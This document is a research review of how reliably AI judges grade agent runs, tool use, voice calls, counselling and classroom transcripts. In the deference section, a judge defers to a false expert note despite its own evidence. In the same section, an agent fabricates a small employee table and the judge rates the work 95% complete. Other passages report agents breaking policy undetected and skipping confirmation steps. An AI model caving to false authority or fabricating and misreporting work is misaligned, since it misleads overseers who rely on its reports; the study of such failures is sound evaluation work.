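The coding judges in Li's study could not run the code, so they had to predict from a patch how it would behave. *AJ-Bench* tests how much judges benefit from checking results directly, using 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software. It includes 516 recorded runs, labeled as successes or failures by people, programs or, for some of the web research, a vote among models. In the web research tasks, the judge can open the pages itself. In the other tasks, a program replays the agent's actions so that the judge can inspect the result.

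The benchmark reports F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of successful runs that the judge passed. A perfect judge scores 100. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

The improvement was largest for office software. Half of those runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every one would have scored 66.7. Without tools, GPT-5 mini scored lower than that on presentations (45.1), text documents (48.4) and spreadsheets (64.4). Tools raised these scores to 76.3, 72.2 and 81.9. A record of clicks and commands probably contains too little information about how the finished document looks.

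Even with access to the evidence, a judge could reach the wrong verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2 could query the databases itself and still passed 57% of the database runs that had failed. About 49% of its errors on these tasks came from misreading what a tool returned and another 42% from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence; few came from failing to check. In a file task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge found every duplicate, considered whether "all" included the last copy, and accepted the agent's reading as defensible. The benchmark's program marked the run as failed, and inspecting the folder couldn't settle the disagreement because it was about what the instruction meant.

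A stronger judge model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from text alone, ahead of GPT-5 mini with tools. Tools did not always help. On file tasks, they lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 69.8 to 62.7.

### Judges that defer to an expert

Judges that use tools to check the environment can also abandon a correct conclusion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges on tasks from AJ-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Each judge assessed a run three times, then three more times with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The added sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts on a single dataset, even though the expert's stated verdict was wrong in those cases.

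In one run, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 queried the database, found all 200 records and passed the run. When given a note saying that the agent had definitely failed, the model made similar queries and found the records again. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but graded the run as a failure and explained, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

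Brown and colleagues had three other models classify the harmful reversals. For the two Claude judges, in 67% to 75% of these the judge investigated properly and then deferred. In others, the judge invented reasons or searched less. In one case of a shorter search, the agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had made up a table of 12 employees. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and noticed the fabrication. When a note said that the work was complete, the judge looked no further than the agent's table and rated the work 95% complete.

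A judge is sometimes right to take an expert's opinion seriously. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict 30% of the time when it had been wrong and the note was therefore right, compared with 18% when the note was false, so it had some ability to tell good advice from bad. An instruction to distrust any earlier review reduced the harmful reversals to 5% but also reduced the helpful ones to 12%. A designer who doesn't need the judge to consider earlier opinions can leave them out of the prompt. This matters because even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

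All these judges had tools, so we can't tell from the main comparison whether a text judge would have deferred more often. But the comparison does show that a judge may change its verdict even after checking the facts itself.

### Errors in the reference, and a better test

Some apparent judge errors are really errors in the reference. Compared with the human labels, Im's database score wrongly passed 7.0% of episodes and wrongly failed 11.2%. It cannot detect a policy breach that leaves the database in the right state. Im cites a study of the same airline domain in which Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy without this kind of check detecting it. The tasks can also be faulty, as half of the airline tasks in the original τ-Bench were.

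Software tests have similar problems. Li gave GPT-5.5 a sample of the coding patches and the maintainers' solutions, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Its verdict differed from the test result on 23% of the patches that failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of those that passed but that most judges had rejected. These differences were no more common among stronger agents' failed patches, so faulty tests probably don't explain why judges accept more of those patches. However, GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human reviewer had yet labelled the patches.

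In a better test, people from outside the project would judge separately whether the agent produced the right result in each run and whether it broke a rule the company cares about. They would have access to both the transcript and the environment. A current frontier model would then judge the same runs twice, once from the full transcript alone and once with tools as well, without seeing anyone else's judgments. If tools corrected most of its errors about results but few of its errors about rules, designers could reserve environment checks for results and try to reduce the errors about rules by writing clearer policies.

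The runs should also come from successive versions of the same agent, so that evaluators can check whether the judge's errors change between versions. This check requires many labels. Li considers two versions whose success rates differ by 5 points and whose results differ on a quarter of the tasks. With a pool of 300 tasks, an evaluator would need reference labels for both versions on about 217 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in success rates. Adding verdicts from a judge about as informative as those Li tested on web agents would reduce that number only to 202.

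## How much do sound, timing and gesture add to the words?

How an agent sounds doesn't affect whether a booking exists, but on a phone call a company may also care whether the agent left the caller time to answer, kept a comfortable pace, or sounded sorry when it apologised. A plain transcript omits these qualities, and *MTVA-Bench* leaves tone of voice and delays off its rubric. Some researchers think the loss is small because the words determine most of the score, and several studies seem to support them.

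The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they often concern different scores. Suppose a rater's overall mark for a call is a weighted average of content (C) and delivery (D), with weight w on content. If the two vary equally and independently, the correlation between the overall mark (R) and content alone is

corr(R, C) = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

With w = 0.8, a text judge that scored content perfectly but never heard the call would have a correlation of 0.97 with the overall mark and zero with delivery. The correlation with the overall mark would be even higher if people who choose their words well also tend to speak well.

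### What an overall label hides

Chandra and colleagues found this problem in two benchmarks for testing speech, SpeakBench and S2S-Arena. Both contain spoken requests, each with two spoken replies from different systems. People listened to the replies and recorded which was better overall. The researchers tried to predict those verdicts with two judges, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The text judge read transcriptions of the replies, and the audio judge heard the recordings.

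The text judge, which had no access to the audio, agreed with people at least as often as the audio judge did on both benchmarks. On SpeakBench, the text judge agreed with people on 59.8% of the pairs and the audio judge on 51.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On S2S-Arena, the figures were 78.8% and 78.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The way raters recorded their verdicts explains part of this. S2S-Arena required a winner even when neither reply was acceptable. If a caller sounded distressed and both systems answered in a cheerful voice, the rater would have to choose between them based on their words. A judge that read only the transcript could then match the rater's label, even though the main fault was in the voices. SpeakBench allowed ties, but a tie could mean that both replies were good or that both were bad, so its labels didn't record shared faults either.

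Chandra and colleagues therefore had two students, one for each benchmark, label the pairs again. Each student judged content, then voice quality (how clean and natural the sound was), then delivery (such as tone, emotion and pace), and finally gave an overall verdict. For each quality, the student either named the better reply or marked both as good or both as bad, so guessing among the four answers would score 25%. The table shows how often three judges matched the new labels. The third is a text judge that also received the researchers' file of sound measurements, such as pitch and speaking rate.

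| Benchmark and quality | Text judge | Audio judge | Text judge with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, content | 60.4% | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| SpeakBench, voice quality | 39.8% | 45.6% | 50.4% |
| SpeakBench, delivery | 29.8% | 21.4% | 39.6% |
| SpeakBench, overall | 62.7% | 61.1% | 68.6% |
| S2S-Arena, content | 57.0% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| S2S-Arena, voice quality | 55.1% | 52.5% | 51.6% |
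| S2S-Arena, delivery | 35.4% | 37.7% | 48.1% |
| S2S-Arena, overall | 45.9% | 47.5% | 57.0% |

Both ordinary judges assessed delivery poorly, and on SpeakBench the audio judge did worse than guessing. Results on the old labels had not shown that those labels gave delivery little weight, or that the audio judge made poor use of the audio.

One SpeakBench pair shows how the measurements could help. A user asked to hear the alphabet spoken slowly in a deep voice, like a film-trailer narrator's. One system recited the letters in that kind of voice and then asked whether the user needed anything else. The other sounded robotic but added a line that fits a trailer, "This fall, letters will never be the same." The second reply looks better as text, and both the text judge and the audio judge preferred it. The judge with measurements preferred the first, as the student did.

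The gains are less impressive because a judge that always answered "both bad" would have scored higher on delivery than any judge in the table. It would have scored 77% on SpeakBench, where the students marked both replies as bad on delivery in 383 of the 497 pairs, and 55% on S2S-Arena, where they did so in 173 of 314. It would also have matched 57.6% of the overall labels on S2S-Arena, slightly more than the judge with measurements.

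Part of the measurements' effect was to make the judge stricter. Among S2S-Arena pairs in which the student had rejected both replies overall, the judge named a winner 73.5% of the time with text alone and 48.6% with the measurements added. But where one reply was better, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 73.5%. The labels also reflect one student's standards on each benchmark. The study's evidence for using separate labels is strong, but its evidence that measurements can substitute for listening is weaker.

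### Audio judges on two-way calls

Interruptions, pauses and changes of pace matter more in a call where both sides can speak at once than in a short reply to a single request. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, tested audio judges on such calls at Salesforce, a business software company. Three trained raters and Gemini 2.5 Flash listened to 152 recorded conversations between a customer-support agent and simulated callers, and scored eight qualities from 1 to 5. The callers had various accents and habits, such as whispering or interrupting.

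The table shows five of the eight. The correlations compare how two raters rank the calls, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Quality | Correlation between two people | Correlation between judge and a person | Judge within one point of the human average | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality during interruptions | 0.27 | 0.12 | 60.5% | 3.05 |
| Natural rhythm and intonation | 0.14 | 0.06 | 69.7% | 3.92 |
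| Matching the caller's pace | 0.11 | 0.10 | 59.9% | 3.88 |
| Handling accents | 0.08 | 0.07 | 94.1% | 4.86 |
| Clear audio | 0.07 | 0.04 | 92.8% | 4.59 |

People hardly agreed with one another, and the judge agreed with them about as well. That is weak support for Sayyad and colleagues' conclusion that the judge could serve as a fourth rater on most qualities. The 94.1% for handling accents is no more reassuring, because nearly every call received close to full marks and a judge that always answered 5 would probably have done as well.

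The researchers attribute the low agreement mainly to scores bunching at the top of the scale. That explanation fits the accent scores but not the interruption scores, which averaged in the middle. Across all their recordings, the three raters' interruption scores were within one point of each other only 17.7% of the time. The interruption criterion covers only clicks and distortion when voices overlap, so a high score doesn't mean the agent was polite about interrupting.

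Labels this noisy can't show whether a judge is good. If raters' errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two single raters. For interruptions, with r = 0.27, three raters produce an average with a reliability of about 0.53, and it would take 11 to reach 0.80. For rhythm and intonation, with r = 0.14, it would take 25. Clearer scoring rules would be cheaper than hiring that many listeners, and the researchers themselves recommend rewriting the criterion on pace.

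They also planted faults in high-quality calls, which gives a better test because the right answer is known. When they distorted eight recordings by clipping the loudest parts, people lowered the score for clear audio on all eight. The judge lowered that score on none, but on four recordings it lowered the score for rhythm and intonation, which people left unchanged. The model evidently detected the distortion but counted it under another criterion, so a developer who read only its clarity scores would have missed the fault.

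The difficulty persisted with newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash came within one point of the human average more often than 2.5 Flash did, but on average Gemini 3.1 Pro scored clear audio 1.52 points lower than people did and pace 1.44 points lower. None of the judges worked from a transcript, so the study can't show how much the words alone would have revealed. It does show that a judge given the recording may still not produce a usable score for delivery.

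### Writing the sounds into the transcript

If audio judges struggle with sound, a designer can have a person or a program describe the sound in words. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested spoken dialogues of several turns in *MTalk-Bench*. Some dialogues depended on meaning, some on tone and emotion, and some on background noise. Model judges assessed the replies from either the raw audio or transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]", while human raters always listened to the audio.

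The researchers report that correlations between judges' and people's scores on non-verbal cues dropped to near zero with raw audio but often exceeded 0.85 with annotated transcripts. Their published averages for whole systems are less extreme. Across ten speech models and a set of human replies, GPT-4o Realtime's scores from audio correlate with people's scores at about 0.37 on tone and emotion and 0.77 on background noise. A judge may rank systems fairly well and still misjudge many individual replies.

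The annotated transcripts also gave the judge cues, such as a caller's sigh, that a judge with the recording would have to detect. Two annotators had written the emotional cues and background sounds into the scripts before speakers acted the emotions and software mixed in the noise. Du and colleagues therefore show that models can reason well about a cue once someone has named it.

Real calls have no script, so in ordinary use software would have to produce the notes. Chandra and colleagues used measurements from software, and their much lower scores on delivery are probably the better guide to what a developer can expect today. Timing is the likely exception, because a program can compute the length of a silence or the overlap between two speakers from timestamps, without interpreting what either person felt. Emotion is harder because the software has to interpret the voice, and the judge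 then has to interpret the software's output.

### An expert's overall impression

The best evidence that words account for most of the score comes from human counselling. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) examines 195 recorded role-plays at a German university. Medical students advised a patient worried about a tick bite or a parent hesitant about a vaccination, and student teachers talked to parents about school. Experts gave each student an overall mark.

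Four model judges read each transcript and scored qualities such as empathy, active listening and the coherence of the conversation. The researchers trained a statistical model on two of the three sets of role-plays to predict the expert's mark from those scores, then tested it on the third. Averaged over the three sets, the correlation between the predictions and the experts' marks was 0.523. Adding features computed from the recordings, including pitch, loudness, smiling and gaze, raised the correlation to 0.533. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.019 to 0.040, so the true gain could be zero or somewhat larger than the estimate.

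On their own, the same added features reached only 0.161. A stricter set, which used only features from sound and picture, including mutual gaze and smiling, reached 0.182 but slightly lowered the result when combined with the words. In one set of role-plays, a microphone failure had left both voices on a single channel, and software had assigned 16.1% of the segments to the wrong person. Correcting those labels raised the average correlation for words alone from 0.493 to 0.523, about three times the gain from all the added features.

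Delivery may still matter in counselling. Hallmen and André were predicting a single overall mark, and they note that the experts' rating forms define good counselling largely in terms of language. One form does include an item on non-verbal behaviour, but they left it out of the judges' questions because a transcript can't show it. They didn't try to predict the experts' scores on that item, so nobody knows whether the words alone would have been enough to predict them.

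The features were also crude, summarising a whole session in a few dozen numbers, such as how often the student smiled. A smile while the patient describes her fear counts the same as a smile while she says goodbye, although an expert would treat them very differently. The words may also reflect some of the delivery already, since a patient who faces a cold or distracted student may say less and ask fewer questions. In that case delivery affects the mark, but the features add little to the words. That would help someone who wants to rank students by overall quality from transcripts, but not someone who wants to give specific feedback, such as telling a student to stop interrupting.

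### Classrooms, where the pattern differs

A study of kindergartens in Hong Kong compared text with video on separate qualities rather than on one overall mark. Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *I Code or AI Code*, had GPT-5 read transcripts of 71 classroom observations and apply all three domains of the CLASS protocol. Trained raters had scored the same observations from video. These are the correlations between the two:

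| CLASS domain | Correlation | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.41 | Warmth, sensitivity, regard for the children's views |
| Instructional support | 0.20 | Developing ideas, feedback, language |
| Classroom organisation | 0.12 | Managing behaviour, use of time, keeping children engaged |

Critics of transcripts would predict the result for classroom organisation. An observer can see children waiting in line with nothing to do, or a teacher settling two of them by moving closer, but a transcript may include neither. The researchers give the same explanation, and mention movement and the layout of the room.

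The lack of images can't explain all the results in the table. Instructional support depends mostly on talk, yet its correlation was too low to distinguish from zero with 71 observations. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch had reached 0.48 in that domain with older models and a different method. Emotional support, which ought to depend on faces and tone, had the highest correlation, perhaps because teachers also express warmth in what they say. No person scored the lessons from the transcripts, so the study can't separate errors caused by missing information from errors GPT-5 made with the information it had.

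The sample is also small, so the result for classroom organisation is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.35. The researchers preferred classrooms with one teacher and excluded most of their videos to get clear recordings. Noisier rooms might produce worse transcripts and lower agreement.

Two of the study's other statistics could mislead a designer who reads them quickly. People and GPT-5 barely agreed on which lessons were better organised, even though their average scores for classroom organisation were almost identical, at 5.12 and 5.13. Fong and colleagues also report a weighted kappa of 0.68 across the ten narrower qualities within the domains, but that figure probably comes largely from differences between the qualities. Both people and GPT-5 gave much higher marks for managing behaviour than for developing ideas, and a judge can learn that pattern without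 being able to tell a good lesson from a poor one.

### When people read, listen or watch

Experiments with human judges avoid the problem of models that process audio poorly. Psychologists have used such experiments to study empathic accuracy, which is how well people can tell what a stranger was thinking or feeling. They film a conversation, then ask a participant to watch the video and write down the thoughts and feelings they remember having. Other people guess these from the recording, and the researchers score how closely the guesses match.

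In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) describe an early comparison by Gesn and Ickes (1999). People received the full video, the sound alone, or the video with the voices filtered to make the words unintelligible. They did about equally well in the first two conditions and far worse in the third, and Gesn and Ickes concluded that accuracy came mainly from the words. But nobody read a transcript, and everyone who heard the words also heard the voice, so the experiment couldn't show how accurate people would be from the words alone.

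Hall and Schmid Mast recorded video of students arguing about the most influential films of the decade, then gave 16 short excerpts to 197 other students. Each of the 197 had to infer the recorded students' thoughts, their feelings or both. The maximum score was 32.

| What people received | Asked for thoughts and feelings | Asked for feelings | Asked for thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 9.06 | 9.00 | 7.29 |
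| Sound only | 8.86 | 7.94 | 7.11 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 6.38 | 6.41 |
| Silent picture | 4.15 | 5.38 | 4.70 |

When the researchers shuffled a sample of answers so that they no longer matched their excerpts, the average score was 1.89. Taking that score as zero, readers in the first column were about 59% as accurate as people with the full video, and listeners about 97%. The words contributed most, the voice added a good deal, and the picture added little once people could hear. When people had to infer only thoughts, the differences were smaller and could have arisen by chance.

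These results suggest that reading a transcript loses relatively little of what a caller was thinking, but that it is probably better to listen when judging how she felt. Even people with the full video earned less than a third of the available points. The scoring may also be slightly biased towards words, because the students in the films heard themselves speak before writing down what they had felt.

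Later papers have sometimes overstated how accurately people can judge from a transcript alone. *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2009) compared pictures, sound and the two together. It introduces the experiment by describing the two earlier studies as finding that verbal information alone gave about the same accuracy as fuller information. That is true if "verbal" includes the sound of the voice, but Hall and Schmid Mast's readers did clearly worse than people who could hear the voices.

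More channels of communication don't always help. *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017) found in five experiments with 1,772 people that they judged emotions more accurately from the voice alone than when they could use several senses. Kraus argues that people often express feelings deliberately through the voice, and that listeners who can't see the speaker can concentrate on it.

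Research on lying suggests that seeing and hearing a speaker is not enough to judge honesty. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. In 262 of the 384 groups, people could both see and hear the speaker. To check whether an agent told the truth, a company would do much better to compare the agent's statements with the tool results than to have someone listen for an honest tone.

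Some qualities depend on how words and delivery fit together. Weisbuch, Ambady and colleagues filmed people in conversation and had one group of judges rate transcripts, another rate silent videos and a third rate how likeable the people seemed in the full recording. People tended to be rated more likeable when their transcript and silent-video ratings were consistent. Judges may rate the words "I'm so sorry to hear that" and a bright voice highly when each is scored separately, but the combination can sound insincere. A designer who averages separate scores for text and sound would miss this.

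### Testing delivery itself

None of these studies varies an agent's delivery while keeping its words fixed and then asks judges and listeners about the quality that the change should affect. An experiment could do this with perhaps 200 short exchanges from service calls. Researchers would make two recordings of each exchange with the same words, one in which the agent sounds as the company wants and one with a single fault, such as an apology in a cheerful voice or a four-second silence before an answer. Enough people would rate the affected quality to produce a reliable label, and they would hear the recordings in mixed order so that they couldn't compare the two versions directly.

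Model judges would then grade each recording from a plain transcript, a transcript with timestamps, a transcript with software measurements of the voice, and the audio. Judges given the plain transcript could not tell the two recordings in a pair apart, because the texts are the same. The useful comparison would be between the other judges' grades and the human listeners' grades, made separately for pauses, interruptions, pace and emotion. If timestamps were enough to grade pauses but only human listeners caught an insincere apology, a designer could have models grade pauses from an annotated transcript and have people grade sincerity.

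A comparison that keeps the words identical exaggerates how much a text judge misses in practice, because a real caller may say "let me finish" when the agent talks over them. The researchers would therefore also need a random sample of ordinary calls in which listeners had marked delivery faults. They could compare the share of these faults that a text judge detects from callers' reactions with its false alarm rate on calls without such faults, to estimate how often the words reveal delivery problems. Tests of gesture could wait for agents that have a visible body or can see the user, because gestures can't be seen on an ordinary phone call.

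## Is the evidence missing, or is the judge weak?

A judge may miss an insincere apology because it can't hear the speaker's voice. But judges also make mistakes when the transcript contains all the evidence they need. Mohammadi's all-steps judge could read the invented promises and still missed most of them, and Im's judges passed forbidden database changes even though they could see the tool calls. A judge's poor performance therefore has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different fix.

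| Explanation | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The text lacks the evidence | People who read the same text fail too, while people with more access succeed | Record more, or use another grader |
| The judge overlooks the evidence | People, a stronger model or a better method find the fault in the same text | Change the model or how it reads |
| The rubric never asks | The same judge catches the fault once a question covers it | Add or reword a criterion |
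| People disagree too | Trained raters give the same run different verdicts | Settle the rule, or collect more ratings |

### A food-ordering judge that noticed more than it reported

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns, and a built-in model judge scored each one. People then read the conversations, including the tool calls, and recorded recurring problems as patterns.

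In one batch, readers found nine patterns, and the automatic check had caught two of them. With so few patterns, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. People found these problems by reading, so the transcripts must have contained the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish faults visible in a single turn from faults visible only when a reader compares several turns. For example, a customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To grade the last step, a judge has to find the offer made three turns earlier and check that the agent ordered that drink at that price.

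| Fault | What a reader must examine | How often the judge catches it, in the researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a statistic or replies in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| The agent quotes a wrong price | One turn and the cart | Low |
| The agent claims to have added an item that isn't in the cart | Several turns | Low |
| The agent skips the confirmation step, or ignores a clear confirmation | Several turns | Very low |
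| The agent loses track of which offer the customer is accepting | The whole conversation | Almost never |

The last column contains the researchers' ratings rather than measured rates, so it is weak evidence that judges do worse as faults spread over more turns. The paper is also inconsistent about what the judge saw. It describes the judge as scoring the transcript, but attributes some misses to the judge scoring only the last turn. If the judge saw only the last turn, the evidence was in the transcript but wasn't shown to the judge, and showing it the whole conversation might fix those misses.

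The rubric was also too narrow. The judge passed or failed each conversation on three broad qualities: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. Half of the 30 patterns that readers confirmed across the project fitted none of these. Eight were about tracking the cart and the order, three about safeguards such as the confirmation step, two about recovering from a problem, and two about safety, such as allergies.

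The judge often wrote about such problems anyway, because it could describe a suspected bug in its own words. It did so in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the confirmation step or the cart. It filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. None of the notes affected whether a conversation passed, because the software that decided this did not use the judge's scores. The software failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Much of the judge's apparent failure to notice problems was therefore a fault in the surrounding software.

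The quality of the notes is less clear. Zhang and colleagues sorted them by keyword and didn't compare them with the readers' findings. In a separate check, two people read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), whereas the judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of the conversations it assessed. Both readers missed some defects, but if those 80 conversations were typical, many of the judge's notes were false alarms, and failing every conversation that had a note would block many good ones.

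Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the pass-or-fail decision, but they haven't tested this. They predict that the new categories would mostly correct the labels. They also predict that to catch more faults across turns, the judge would need to see how the cart and the open offer changed.

The check's pass rate is weak evidence about the agent until someone measures how many faults the check misses. Suppose the check flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of the faulty ones. If it never flags a clean conversation, 50% of conversations are faulty (0.10 / 0.20). If it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, 33% are faulty ((0.10 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05)). When the check flags nothing, as in the batch of 100, this calculation can't give a rate above zero, however many conversations are faulty.

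### Changing only the rubric

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge and the text fixed and varied the rubric. The judge graded security reports on simulated cloud systems and had a full inventory of each system to check the reports against. When asked only for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had left out an important weakness. When given six specific yes-or-no checks, it caught every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones. Because the judge had the inventory both times, the improvement came from the questions.

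The person who wrote the six checks knew which faults the reports contained, which a designer usually doesn't. But a rubric with a more open question, whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory, caught all the omissions its writer hadn't anticipated. When models reviewed that rubric, they deleted the question as vague, and the catch rate on these omissions fell to between 8% and 25%.

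Adding questions can also make grading less accurate. Twelve model-written checks caught every flawed report but passed only 4% of the correct ones, mostly because they tested for things the task didn't require, such as advice on fixing a weakness. A report had to satisfy every check to pass, so even small error rates add up. If ten checks each independently fail 5% of good reports, only about 60% of good reports (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten.

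Three Claude models of different sizes passed between 96% and 100% of correct reports when they used the six specific checks. When the same models rated reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 counted as a pass, they passed 12.5%, 56% and 79%. Wide differences between judges can therefore come from a vague rubric, so a designer should check the rubric before paying for a larger model. All three models come from one company, and judges from different companies might differ more even with specific checks.

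A scoring scale can also create errors. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the judges could give a proof only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while human graders also used the marks in between. Of 45 proofs that the judges passed and the human graders failed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. A judge had no middle mark for a proof it assessed as largely right but incomplete, so it had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 counted as a pass.

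### Changing only how the judge reads

*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) kept the transcripts and the rubric the same and changed the judge's method. Two supervisors had rated 30 therapy sessions with people who have serious mental illness. Their scale has 60 items in ten categories, such as whether the therapist set an agenda or reviewed the patient's homework. Three models that can run on a clinic's own computers then scored the same items from the transcripts.

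Each model received either all 60 items at once or one category of six at a time. It either gave its score and then justified it, or copied out relevant quotations, assessed them, and then gave a score. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on items the therapist met and items the therapist didn't, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-E4B | Gemma4-26B |
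|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 items, score first | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All 60 items, evidence first | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Six items at a time, score first | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Six items at a time, evidence first | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Asking Qwen for evidence first barely helped on the full 60-item scale, but raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.72 once the researchers had split the scale. Neither change added evidence to the transcripts, so at least part of Qwen's original shortfall came from how it read them. The larger Gemma model improved greatly when it had to find evidence first, but didn't need the split. The smaller Gemma model did best with the simplest method, so a method that helps one judge may make another worse.

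The 0.72 may be slightly too high because Pillai and colleagues picked the best of many combinations on the same 30 sessions. Repeated runs of that combination gave 0.70 to 0.72, so random variation in the model's answers accounts for little of the gain. Kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46, still well below the 0.71 between the two supervisors on the ten sessions they both rated.

### Could lost tone explain the remaining gap?

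Pillai and colleagues kept only the transcripts, not the recordings, and suggest that the loss of tone, pace and emotion may explain part of the remaining gap. That is plausible for a few items, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because only one of the 60 items mentions tone of voice, by asking whether the therapist sounded empathetic. If chance agreement were 0.6, the difference between kappas of 0.46 and 0.71 would amount to ten extra disagreements in every 100 ratings. The tone item accounts for fewer than two in every 100 ratings, so most of the gap would remain unexplained even if the judge always got that item wrong.

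Other items may depend partly on delivery, such as whether the therapist seemed open rather than defensive. But Qwen's weakest categories were collaboration (0.53), feedback (0.54) and guided discovery (0.55). Their items mostly concern what the therapist said, such as asking how the patient felt about the previous session or using questions to examine an assumption. Qwen scored higher in the two categories where tone should matter most, understanding (0.63) and interpersonal effectiveness (0.78), but those two estimates are very uncertain, and the paper doesn't give a separate result for the tone item.

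The supervisors may not have heard the tone either, since the paper says they rated "session transcripts". If they only read the transcripts, the missing sound can't explain why they agreed with each other more than with the judge. If they listened to recordings, it could explain some of the gap.

The researchers also lost some evidence when they cleaned the transcripts. They removed fillers such as "um" and short replies such as "Okay", although one item measures whether the therapist spoke without frequent hesitations. A designer could keep this evidence by leaving those words in. The rest of the gap may come mainly from the models' limited clinical judgment, since many items require a judge to decide whether leaving something out was appropriate. The researchers could have tested this explanation by trying a frontier model, but they didn't.

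### Rwandan clinicians and model judges

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, July 2026) compared how six Rwandan clinicians and five model judges rated the same short answers to questions from community health workers. Models had written most of the answers, and other clinicians had written the rest. The judges received the full rubric of 11 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, so they had both the text and the questions.

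Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the clinicians, matching them on 4 of the 11 criteria. A match meant that the judge's expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians', which doesn't show that they agreed about individual replies. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. Both read the same replies, so these opposite errors reflect different standards rather than anything missing from the text.

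The judges also rated longer replies higher, despite instructions to ignore length. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 3.4 for Gemini and 2.6 for Claude, compared with 1.2 for both GPT-5 and the clinicians. Longer replies may sometimes be better, but the clinicians favored them much less than Gemini and Claude did.

The judges did worst on demographic bias. Nearly all of them gave every reply a perfect score for avoiding it, while the clinicians found bias in some. Williams et al. attribute the differences between judges and clinicians mainly to knowledge of local medical practice, which the rubric didn't supply. You et al. would call this a missing fact. A designer could try adding Rwandan guidelines and worked examples to the prompt, which Williams et al. suggest but didn't test.

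A lack of local knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure, because the judges didn't fail in the same way on a separate criterion on understanding local context. The judges may have looked for openly prejudiced wording, while the clinicians considered which patients could follow the advice. If so, a more precise criterion would help, but the study can't show which explanation is right. Williams and colleagues also note that GPT-4.1 had matched physicians on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with narrower yes-or-no criteria, which suggests that broad five-point ratings may have been part of the problem.

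The clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard too. Their odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when another clinician had written the reply. Those replies may have been better in ways the judges missed, or the clinicians may have preferred a familiar style. Agreement between pairs of clinicians averaged a kappa of only 0.32, even though they had discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Kappa averaged 0.22 between judges and clinicians and 0.53 between pairs of judges.

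### How much agreement is possible

A judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another, because each person makes some errors that the judge needn't repeat. Agreement between people is therefore not a ceiling for judges, though evaluators often treat it as one. When the kappa between clinicians is 0.32, for instance, a judge at 0.22 may be able to improve by more than 0.10.

If two raters' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, even a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at only √r. Averaging several raters' scores raises this limit to the square root of the average's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula gives that reliability.

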